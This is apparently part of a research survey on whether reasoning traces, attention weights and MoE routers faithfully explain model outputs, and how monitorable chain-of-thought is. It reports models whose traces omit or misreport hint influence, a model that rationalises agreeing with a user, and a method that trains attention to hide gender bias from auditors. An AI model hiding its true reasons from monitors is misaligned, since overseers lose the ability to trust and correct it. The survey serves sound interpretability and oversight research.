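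direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

averaged over questions. To get the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava removed the hint from the prompt and kept the trace that it had produced. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for every model and dataset. So traces that don't mention the hint can still carry part of its influence, and they are not just decoration added after the model has settled on an answer. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata tag, and the indirect effect with the black squares.

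This shows that the text has a causal role, but a reader still can't learn from the text why the model argued for that answer. That information seems to be inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava could decode words such as "professor" from the outputs of attention layers while the model was writing traces that never used them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) also cites a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained small classifiers on hidden states from before the first word of the trace. The classifiers predicted hint use as accurately as a language model that read the entire trace.

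#### The reply

Barez and colleagues respond to the objection by granting that hint tests might overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This doesn't address whether an omission counts as unfaithfulness. Their definition of completeness gives a better response, because it requires a faithful trace to disclose the factors that were critical to the answer, though not to describe every computation. A hint that changed the answer is such a factor, so leaving it out is a serious gap even if every sentence in the trace is true.

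Zaman and Srivastava are still right that leaving something out of a trace is different from giving a false account, and a mention rate doesn't distinguish them. Barez and colleagues describe a clear case of a false account, from work by Lindsey and colleagues. A model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its trace showed a derivation that reached 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value of 0.8.

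Young's figures for the professor hint suggest that this kind of misreporting may be common. Only 54 of the 2,034 traces (2.7%) failed both classifiers, so few left the professor out altogether. Another 883 (43%) passed only the pipeline, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified these as mentioning the professor without treating the suggestion as a reason for the answer. Limited space doesn't explain the omission, because these traces had room to mention the professor and give a different reason. People would need to check a sample by hand to find out how many give a false account, since Claude Sonnet 4 may have misclassified some and some answers may have changed by chance.

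## Whether answers depend on the reasoning trace

Hint tests check whether a trace mentions one known influence. Other experiments test whether the answer depends on the trace by changing it or by stopping the model partway through writing it.

### Why writing can help

A transformer runs through its layers once for every token it writes. During a run, information moves up through the layers and to later positions, but never back down. The model can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a token, which it then reads as input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use this fact to work out how much a model can do without writing.

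Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model can do only five steps in one run. The model can't finish without a trace, but it can if it writes down its result after every five steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) describes attention heads that retrieve such results. For example, when a model is counting and writes "Step 5", one of these heads attends to "Step 4" earlier in the text.

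Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their measure opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can carry out between one readable piece of text and the next, where each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, they calculated that the depth is at most

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

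where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm appears because a network can add T numbers in log₂ T rounds by adding them in pairs. The limit is 4,450 for a text of 1,024 tokens and 4,490 for one of 32,768, so a longer prompt hardly deepens the computation. But every token the model writes allows another run of about the same depth.

These counts don't convert into steps of reasoning, because one step that a person would recognise may take many basic operations. They do support an argument from necessity: if a task needs a longer chain of dependent operations than fits into one run, the model has to write something down on the way. This fits an analysis of 20 benchmarks, cited by Pan and colleagues, in which traces helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less or not at all with other tasks.

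### Truncation, errors, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a set of tests that later researchers still use. They took a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 traces per question, and changed the traces in four ways:

1. **Truncation.** They cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the rest of the trace probably didn't determine it.
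2. **Inserted error.** Another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that sentence.
3. **Paraphrase.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the trace. If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information that a human reader would miss.
4. **Filler.** They replaced the trace with dots. If accuracy stays as high as with the trace, the model benefits from the extra computation and not from the content.

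The model's answer to one algebra question clearly depended on its trace. In the question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct answer. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. They say the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

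Other kinds of question gave very different results. The middle columns of the table show, roughly, the average share of answers that differed from the original when the researchers changed the trace at different points:

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
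| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point. The model must have switched from right to wrong nearly as often as from wrong to right, so answers can depend on the trace even when it barely improves accuracy.

Unchanged answers are harder to interpret. A model may be able to answer a science question with or without a trace, just as it can often do without an expert that it normally uses. If truncation leaves the answer unchanged, the rest of the trace was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it in the full run. The error test has a similar problem, because the answer can stay the same whether the model ignores the mistake, fixes it without comment, or points it out, as a reader would want.

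Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. The dots didn't help on any set of questions. The necessity argument gives a possible reason. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. But dots do give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that their model did worse with dots on some tasks because its training hadn't included such strings, so their result may not hold for models trained on them.

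Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the model with 175 billion did. In a separate test with sums, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a model that can answer a question correctly without a trace will give the same answer with one, so the test mainly measures whether the model needed the trace to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to determine the model's internal reasoning.

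Their traces averaged four sentences, whereas recent models often write thousands of tokens. Much of this text seems to have little effect on the answer. In a 2025 study of open models by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal influence on answers to mathematics questions. A 2026 study by Ye and others, cited by Young, found that tokens lose influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of a trace. Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine cautioned that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

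### Traces that work without meaning what they say

If changing the trace changes the answer, the text has an effect, but the model might still not use it as a reader would. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Kambhampati compares traces to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

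Answers seem to depend more on the trace when problems are large. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, models with swapped traces kept their accuracy until the problems got large, and then it collapsed, as expected from the necessity argument. A model can solve a small problem in its hidden states with almost any text as the trace, but for a large one it needs the trace to store the right intermediate results.

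A trace can also be partly right about what the model did. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, so the perimeter is 30. Suppose the trace gives the hypotenuse as 16, but later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and reaches 30. Using 16 would have given 33.

The 13 must have come from a computation that isn't in the trace. The model may have worked out the square root again in its hidden states, or it may have memorized the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13, which is common in textbooks. The answer could still depend on the trace, because the plan to find the hypotenuse and add up the sides might be necessary. Such a trace could pass a truncation test even though it is wrong about where the 13 came from. Barez and colleagues call it partially useful, since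 the answer is right but the written steps are wrong.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent corrections in reasoning traces that nobody had tampered with. In one problem, a boy has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. It later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change, and its final answer was correct. The error looks more like a slip in writing than a mistaken calculation, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

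Such corrections were rare across five models from 2024, appearing in at most 0.12% of correct answers to school mathematics problems and in 0.4% to 2.1% of correct answers to a harder set. Arcuschin and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound, and think the models had probably memorised the answers in these cases. Barez and colleagues cite this work when they write that silent errors "appear frequently" in multi-step mathematics, but the rates don't support that claim.

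Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces that reached correct answers through clearly illogical steps on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Some of these problems were newer than the models' training data, so memorisation can't explain every case. The researchers acknowledge that some of the steps may have been genuine mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer.

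### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Truncation can show that a model would give the same answer if it stopped early. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, also looked inside the model. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from the first part of a trace:

- A probe, which is a small network that they trained to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states.
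- Forced answering, in which they cut off the trace and made the model answer at once.
- A monitor, which is another language model that reads the trace so far and names an answer only if the text has indicated one.

If the probe is right long before the monitor, the hidden states contain the answer before the text reveals it. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. They measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and calculated the difference between that rate and the monitor's. A difference of zero means that both accuracies rose at the same rate, as they should if the written steps led the model to the answer.

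| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the results depended heavily on question difficulty. On the recall questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start and the monitor caught up later. On the harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS-120B, however, still had a considerable gap between the probe and the monitor on the science questions.

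In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. One of these questions was about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

That term may be too strong. A probe shows only an association, since information about the answer can be present in hidden states before the model has settled on it. Forced answering is better evidence, because the model itself produces the answer. But even a model with a good first guess can benefit from checking it. On a question about Python, the probe favoured the answer for an older version until the model noted a difference between versions in its trace, and then both the trace and the probe switched. When Boppana and colleagues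 stopped each trace on the recall questions once the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text they skipped was unnecessary, but some of it corrected a few answers.

They also counted the steps at which a trace backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the traces with constantly high confidence and 4.5% in the others. The abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but these figures show only about twice the rate. The shifts and the written reconsiderations also did not follow each other in a consistent order. A phrase like "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model's prediction is changing at that moment.

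Model size also mattered. On the recall questions, a probe could predict the answer of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 early in the trace. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Smaller models seem to need the trace for questions that larger ones can answer from memory.

#### Reasons made to fit an answer

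Arcuschin and colleagues found signs that an early preference for one answer can shape the trace. They asked ten models 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to both versions of a question about the release dates of two films, in 25 of 25 attempts for one version and 23 of 25 for the other. It did so by giving different dates for one of the films, whose release date it could not recall.

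Arcuschin and colleagues looked for a consistent lean towards yes or no across similar questions. By their criteria, between 3.2% and 19.6% of pairs showed this pattern, depending on the model. Probes could partly detect the lean before the trace began, but the researchers have not established that it caused the invented facts. The wording of a question may instead change which date the model recalls, and the answer would then follow from that date. In that case, the answer would depend on the trace, and the fault would be in the model's memory.

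#### An explanation given afterwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by lookup but said that it had carried the one. This example is often cited as evidence against treating reasoning traces as explanations. Researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5.

Barez and colleagues list this case among the failures of reasoning traces, but the model answered in a single word and explained its method only when asked afterwards, so there was no trace for the answer to depend on. The case shows that a model can calculate in one way and describe another, presumably because it learned to describe addition from textbooks. It doesn't show that the model would calculate the same way if it wrote out the digits and the carrying before answering, since later steps could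 then use the written digits.

The same research includes a trace that did match the computation. The problem required the square root of 0.64, and the model's features showed it computing the root of 64, as the trace implied. It got 8 even when the prompt suggested a different final answer. A model's traces can therefore describe its computation on some problems and not on others.

### When the model has to write

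A model's ability to answer without its trace should be less of a problem on harder tasks, because the model has to write down more of its intermediate results. In the 20-step example, a trace that records every fifth result leaves out 16 of them, but someone who knew the procedure could still check the four recorded results and find roughly where a mistake occurred.

Traces are still worth reading despite the failures, mainly because they can help a reader detect particular kinds of behaviour. Researchers call how well a trace allows this its monitorability. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a trace can omit much of the computation and still contain what the reader is looking for. Young cites a 2025 argument by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites supporting results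 from Emmons and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a trace, and from Guan and colleagues, who found in 2026 that most current frontier models are fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

The argument from necessity still has two gaps. First, it doesn't cover influences that need little computation. A model can choose the option a professor suggested without a long chain of steps, so the argument gives no reason to expect the trace to mention the professor. Second, it shows only that the text must carry information, not that the words have their ordinary meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that models should keep using words much as people do because they first learn to imitate human writing. The researchers think this still holds for current reasoning models but could weaken if developers greatly scale up training that rewards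 correct answers.

#### Newer designs

The argument also depends on how much a model can compute between written tokens, and some newer designs could increase that amount. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that run their layers repeatedly before writing each token. More loops add computation that doesn't appear in the trace, which might make the trace less informative. In the standard setting, the average monitorability score over eight tasks changed little as the number of loops rose from four to eight, going from 74.7% to 74.8% for the larger model and from 73.5% to 71.3% for the smaller.

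Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With eight loops, the larger model scored 100% on legal judgment questions and 38.5% on safety questions. Extra loops lowered its science score from 64.8% to 51.0% but raised its health score from 57.1% to 71.3%. The kind of task affected scores far more than the number of loops did.

For other designs, the estimated opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes by revising drafts over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's opaque serial depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't. Choosing between these estimates requires testing whether people can understand the drafts.

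Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose counting a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human text and similar material, and if developers have not since changed the model to treat it as another kind of data. By this measure, unwritten depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly along with the number of layers. Designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next without turning them into text could increase it greatly.

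The issue became public in September 2026, when *Fortune* reported that safety experts feared the design of OpenAI's Astra could make future AI agents harder to monitor (article listed in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as replying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a model could do ten steps per run instead of five, it could complete a ten-step task without writing down any intermediate results, but it would still have to write down at least one in a 20-step task.

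Depth limits only how much a model can compute without writing. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of most later training, so a model's depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes its traces illegible. They therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, not instead of them.

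## Training a component to serve as an explanation

Attention weights, routers and reasoning traces normally get no training signal for explaining anything. Engineers can add one to the loss, or redesign the component to make it easier for people to read. But they can also train a component to hide what the model's output depends on.

### Hiding a bias

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on certain words while still using them. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

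R = −λ log(1 − Σ_i α_i m_i)

Here α_i is the attention weight on word i, m_i is 1 if the word is on a forbidden list and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the forbidden words get half the attention and 0.01 when they get 1% of it. The penalty discourages the model from attending to forbidden words, but not from using them.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. Most of the surgeons were men, and the researchers removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender a stronger clue. They then put gender words such as "she" and "Mr." on the forbidden list. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of models that never had those words:

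| Model | Attention to gender words, without and with penalty | Accuracy, without and with penalty | Accuracy without gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention directly over word vectors | 51.4%, 1.3% | 96.3%, 96.2% | 93.8% |
| LSTM | 50.3%, under 0.01% | 96.4%, 96.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT (highest of its heads) | 99.7%, under 0.001% | 97.2%, 97.4% | 95.0% |

The first model put almost no attention on gender words but must still have used them, because its accuracy of 96.2% was 2.4 points higher than without those words. The gap is small because the biographies contain other clues to the profession. A second task, with labels that depended only on pronouns, gives clearer evidence. The same kind of model was right 99.2% of the time with 0.8% of its attention on pronouns, but only 66.8% of the time when the pronouns were removed.

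Despite the penalty, the models used the forbidden words in ways that also make ordinary heatmaps misleading. In the model without an encoder, the vectors for these words grew longer, which made up for their small weights. If the weight on a word falls from 51.4% to 1.3%, a vector about 40 times as long contributes as much as before. The LSTM could instead carry the information to the hidden states of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, while the accuracy of the model without an encoder fell to about 50%.

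The penalty did not always work as well. In one test that penalised attention to an entire film review and left only an irrelevant sentence to attend to, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

#### What readers concluded

Three graduate students looked at heatmaps from the LSTM classifiers, 50 for each kind of attention, and said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none of those with penalised attention, although the model with penalised attention also relied on gender.

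The three readers also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions. Ordinary attention scored 3.00 and penalised attention 2.67. The trained adversary from Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments scored 1.00, because it usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word. The penalty leaves attention on sensible words such as "medicine", so the heatmap still looks plausible. Three readers are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but their answers agreed almost perfectly, probably because they mainly checked whether words like "Ms." were shaded.

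A company could use this kind of training to show a regulator heatmaps with no attention on gender, even though its model discriminates by gender. Checking every attention head wouldn't help, because the BERT result comes from a penalty on whichever head attends most to the forbidden words. A better audit would replace "Ms." with "Mr.", change the pronouns to match, and check whether the prediction changes, since low attention weights can't hide a different output.

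### Training attention to be more faithful

*Staying True to Your Word* blames misleading attention partly on the lack of any training objective for individual words, and tests two objectives that could supply one. The first adds a term to the loss that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word:

(δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − x_t‖²

where T is the number of words, x_t is the input vector of word t, h_t is the hidden state at that position, and δ sets the strength. The second hides 15% of the words at random and trains the network to predict them from the hidden states at their positions.

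Both objectives made predictions depend more on the attention weights. On IMDB reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points for an ordinary LSTM, 43.3 points for one trained with the first objective, and 26.5 points for one trained with the second. The new objectives had a modest effect on overall performance. Across five datasets, with additive attention, the change in F1 ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.7.

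This partly answers Jain and Wallace's objection that very different weights can give the same output. But none of the experiments removed the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed. A classifier can be sensitive to the weight on a hidden state even if that state carries information from other words. The paper reports that hidden states shared about twice as much information with their own words on IMDB under the first objective. This makes the heatmap more credible but does not test it. The paper also describes the method as "by no means" foolproof.

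#### A factor for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the architecture instead of the loss. They gave every word in the vocabulary a factor s that doesn't depend on its context, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

The network learns the factors from the ordinary classification loss. In the simplest version, it multiplies each word's vector by a single number learned for that word, and s is the sum of the entries of the result.

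They did test faithfulness by removing words. They used five datasets and five encoders, including LSTMs and BERT, and ranked words both by attention weight and by the weight times its gradient. The figures below are averages for models with additive attention, using the simplest version of the factors:

| Ranking | Labels changed by removing the top word, without and with factors | Share of words removed before the label changed, without and with factors |
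|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4%, 7.3% | 44%, 39% |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7%, 14.0% | 32%, 17% |

The raw weights became a worse guide to the most important word and only a slightly better guide to the rest. That makes sense, because each hidden state is now multiplied by another factor as well as by α_i. A word with a weight of 0.3 and a factor of 0.1 gets a multiplier of 0.03, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a factor of 2 gets 0.2. The gradient with respect to α includes this factor, which a heatmap of α leaves out.

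Even the large improvement in the second row may not be specific to attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that the factors also reduced the number of removals needed with other rankings, such as integrated gradients. The new models may rely on fewer words, so their labels would change sooner with any reasonable order of removal. Separating the two effects would require comparing each ranking with a random order in the same model. Most F1 scores stayed within about two points of the originals, though BERT lost up to six points on one dataset with a more elaborate version.

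### Routers and experts designed to be readable

An ordinary router scores each expert by multiplying the token's hidden state by a learned vector. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, replaced this with a measure of direction alone:

r_i = τ cos(x, a_i)

Here a_i is a learned vector for expert i, called its anchor, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly the router favours the closest anchors. The cosine is 1 when the hidden state x and the anchor point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so an expert can't get a high score just because its anchor is long.

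This makes the scores easier to compare, but the anchor is a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers still had to look at which tokens went to the expert to find out what it stood for. In one example sentence, "film" went mostly to an expert that often received "film" and "movie". "Positive" went mostly to one whose most common tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah". Ordinary routers also compare the hidden state with one vector per expert, so the gain in readability seems smaller than the paper suggests when it calls them opaque.

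Cosine routing had little effect on accuracy. In models with 256 experts per layer, its perplexity was slightly worse than ordinary routing's when training started with one expert per token (12.57 against 12.45) and slightly better when training started with two (12.52 against 12.57). The cosine router needed about three times as much computation as the ordinary one, but routers account for a small share of the total.

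Cosine routing didn't make the experts more specialised. Three language models scored the coherence of each expert's typical tokens out of ten, and the averages for the two kinds of router differed by less than 0.2. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training procedure determines specialisation and that the advantage of cosine routing is that people can inspect it. They did not test whether removing or altering an expert changed the output in the way its typical tokens would suggest.

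#### Experts that write in one direction

The same researchers tested that in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, which also simplifies the experts. Each expert has just two vectors, w and u, and computes

E(x) = u f(w · x)

where f is a fixed function. Whatever the input, the expert can only add a longer or shorter copy of u to the hidden state, or subtract one. Multiplying u by the matrix that the model uses to score output words gives a list of the words that the expert promotes. One list began with "before", "after" and "prior", and another with European capitals.

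Writing in one direction doesn't guarantee that the direction has a single meaning, although the paper calls these experts monosemantic (single-meaning) by construction. By the researchers' own inspection, about 15% of the 8,192 experts clearly had a single topic and 65% were moderately mixed.

They then blocked experts with clear topics. Blocking one for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7%, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. An expert's word list can therefore be accurate but irrelevant to a particular output.

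As a control, the researchers blocked random experts, which changed nothing. But with 1,024 experts in a layer, a random expert was probably inactive already, so blocking a different active expert would have been a better comparison. Rewriting u for an expert on places gave stronger evidence, because it lowered the probability of place names by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

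The paper tested whether the labels describe what the experts do, with good results for some of them. The models all had at most 84 million parameters. Perplexity was 33.93 with cosine routing and 32.76 with an ordinary router. This comparison shows the router's effect on perplexity, but not the effect of making the experts so simple. Researchers could also use the ordinary router to steer the output.

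#### A record of what influenced the router

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave routers a separate memory s of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds a small learned update to it, and the router at layer L computes its scores from both the hidden state and the memory:

z = W_x x + W_s s

Because the memory is a sum of updates, its effect on the choice between experts a and b splits exactly into one contribution from each earlier layer l:

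c_l = (W_s,a − W_s,b) · Δs_l

where Δs_l is the update at that layer, and W_s,a and W_s,b are the rows of W_s for the two experts. The researchers call the list of contributions a ledger. If three layers contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the memory favours expert a by 0.7. But the hidden state might favour expert b by 1.0, and then b still gets the higher score. The ledger is exact for the memory and leaves out everything else.

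The routers used the memory. Removing its contribution changed which two experts ran in 87.6% of decisions in one family of models and 69.9% in the other. Javat and Kazakov also removed single updates, let the rest of the model recompute, and compared the effects with the ledger. The rank correlations between the two were 0.37 in the first family and 0.82 in the second. A score that multiplied each update by a gradient correlated more strongly with the effects, at 0.77 and 0.89, because it accounts for how later layers respond.

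The memory increased computation by less than 1% and changed perplexity by +0.19% and −0.06%. Results on other tasks were inconclusive for the second family. According to the paper, the ledger is not a complete causal explanation of routing.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

People can already read a reasoning trace, so the aim of training is to make it more accurate. Rewarding traces for looking good can make them less informative, because a model can earn the reward by leaving out whatever a reader would object to. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward traces that help a reader predict what the model would do on a different input. In the main version of their method, from February 2026, the inputs differ by a cue, much as in the hint test:

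1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and writes a trace.
2. It answers the same question without the cue.
3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the first question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the second answer.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites the trace to be explicit about the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the prediction come out right.
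5. Training makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

Every question had two options, so a simulator that knows the cue changed the answer also knows what the answer would have been. For a question x, the loss is

L = −R log p(t⁺, a⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(t⁻, a⁻ | x))

where t⁺ is a trace that led to a correct prediction, t⁻ is one that did not, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the answers that followed. The weight R is 5 if the trace corrected or spoiled the prediction that the simulator would have made from the answer alone, and smaller otherwise.

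The method doesn't penalise the model for following a cue. In one example, a user had eaten their husband's last donut and suggested that this wasn't a big deal. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the suggestion. After training, the model argued in its trace that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed anyway.

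Hase and Potts scored the traces by

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

which is low if traces hide real influences or report false ones. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers instead of 12%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. The score also rose on kinds of cue that the researchers had kept out of training. Accuracy usually fell by no more than one or two points. For another model, Qwen3-235B, describing the test in the prompt improved the score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for training.

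The gains were much smaller for influences other than planted suggestions:

- When the second question was a more general variation on the first, for instance one about different entities or with "most" changed to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the traces improved.
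- With cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score went from 53% to 57%. In the same experiment, it rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an option.
- Training on cues did not improve traces on the general variations, or the other way round.

Training can also make a trace more accurate by changing the model's behaviour to match it. The weight R is highest mostly in cases where the cue changed the answer, so training can reward the model for following cues as well as for reporting that it did so. Hase and Potts report that values above 5 could make models follow cues more often. They chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

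Of the methods for traces, attention and routing, this one ties its reward most directly to faithfulness, because it checks the simulator's prediction against what the model did. But the check covers only the difference between two inputs. Hase and Potts did not test whether the answer depended on the other steps by cutting traces short or inserting errors, as Lanham and colleagues had.

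## The evidence compared across components

Researchers have tested attention weights, gates, routing and reasoning traces in different ways, so a result for one component often has no counterpart for another. Most of the experiments are of five kinds:

- Agreement with ablation: remove whatever has the largest value and check whether the output changes more than it does after removing something else.
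- Alternative values: give the component very different values and check whether the output stays the same.
- Direct intervention: change the component, or a sentence of the trace, and check whether the output changes as the usual claim predicts.
- Retraining: train a new model without some input or part and measure how much worse it does.
- Omission: take something known to influence the output and check whether the component gives any sign of it.

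| Component | Usual claim | Tests applied | Main result | Hardly tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in recurrent classifiers | Words with large weights drove the output | All five | Weights tend to fall on informative words, but very different weights often give the same output | Omission in models not trained to hide anything |
| Attention in transformers | The same, for one head or an average of many | Agreement with ablation, alternative values, direct intervention, omission | Averaged weights mislead, but weights calibrated against ablation do well | Retraining; omission in large language models |
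| Gates and feature weights | Features with large gates matter most | Agreement with ablation, retraining, omission | Good rankings in some models, nearly reversed in one | Alternative values and direct intervention in trained networks |
| Routing to experts | Chosen experts show the subject, and large weights show which experts mattered | Agreement with ablation, alternative values, direct intervention | Few experts have one subject, and weights barely predict the effect of removal at a single token | Retraining; omission |
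| Reasoning traces | The stated reasons produced the answer | All five | Answers to hard problems often depend on the trace, but traces often leave out or misreport an influence | Retraining in large models |

"All five" somewhat overstates the evidence in both rows where it appears. For recurrent classifiers, the omission test comes mainly from Pruthi and colleagues, who trained their models to hide the use of gender. For traces, the closest thing to retraining is making a model forget a written step, which Young describes as a causal alternative to analysing the text afterwards. Tutek and colleagues proposed this test in 2025, and Zaman and Srivastava applied it to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

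The omission test that is missing for routing would be easy to set up. Researchers could plant one hint that changes a model's answer and another that doesn't, then check whether the first changes the choice of experts more.

### Causes of failure that recur

Many models can compute the same output with very different values of the component offered as an explanation. This is true of attention in recurrent classifiers and, in long texts, in transformer heads. It is also true of gates, because later weights can compensate for a gate's size. It is less true of routing, because a different set of experts computes something different, though on easy tokens the difference hardly matters. Researchers have sometimes replaced reasoning traces with dots or irrelevant text without lowering accuracy.

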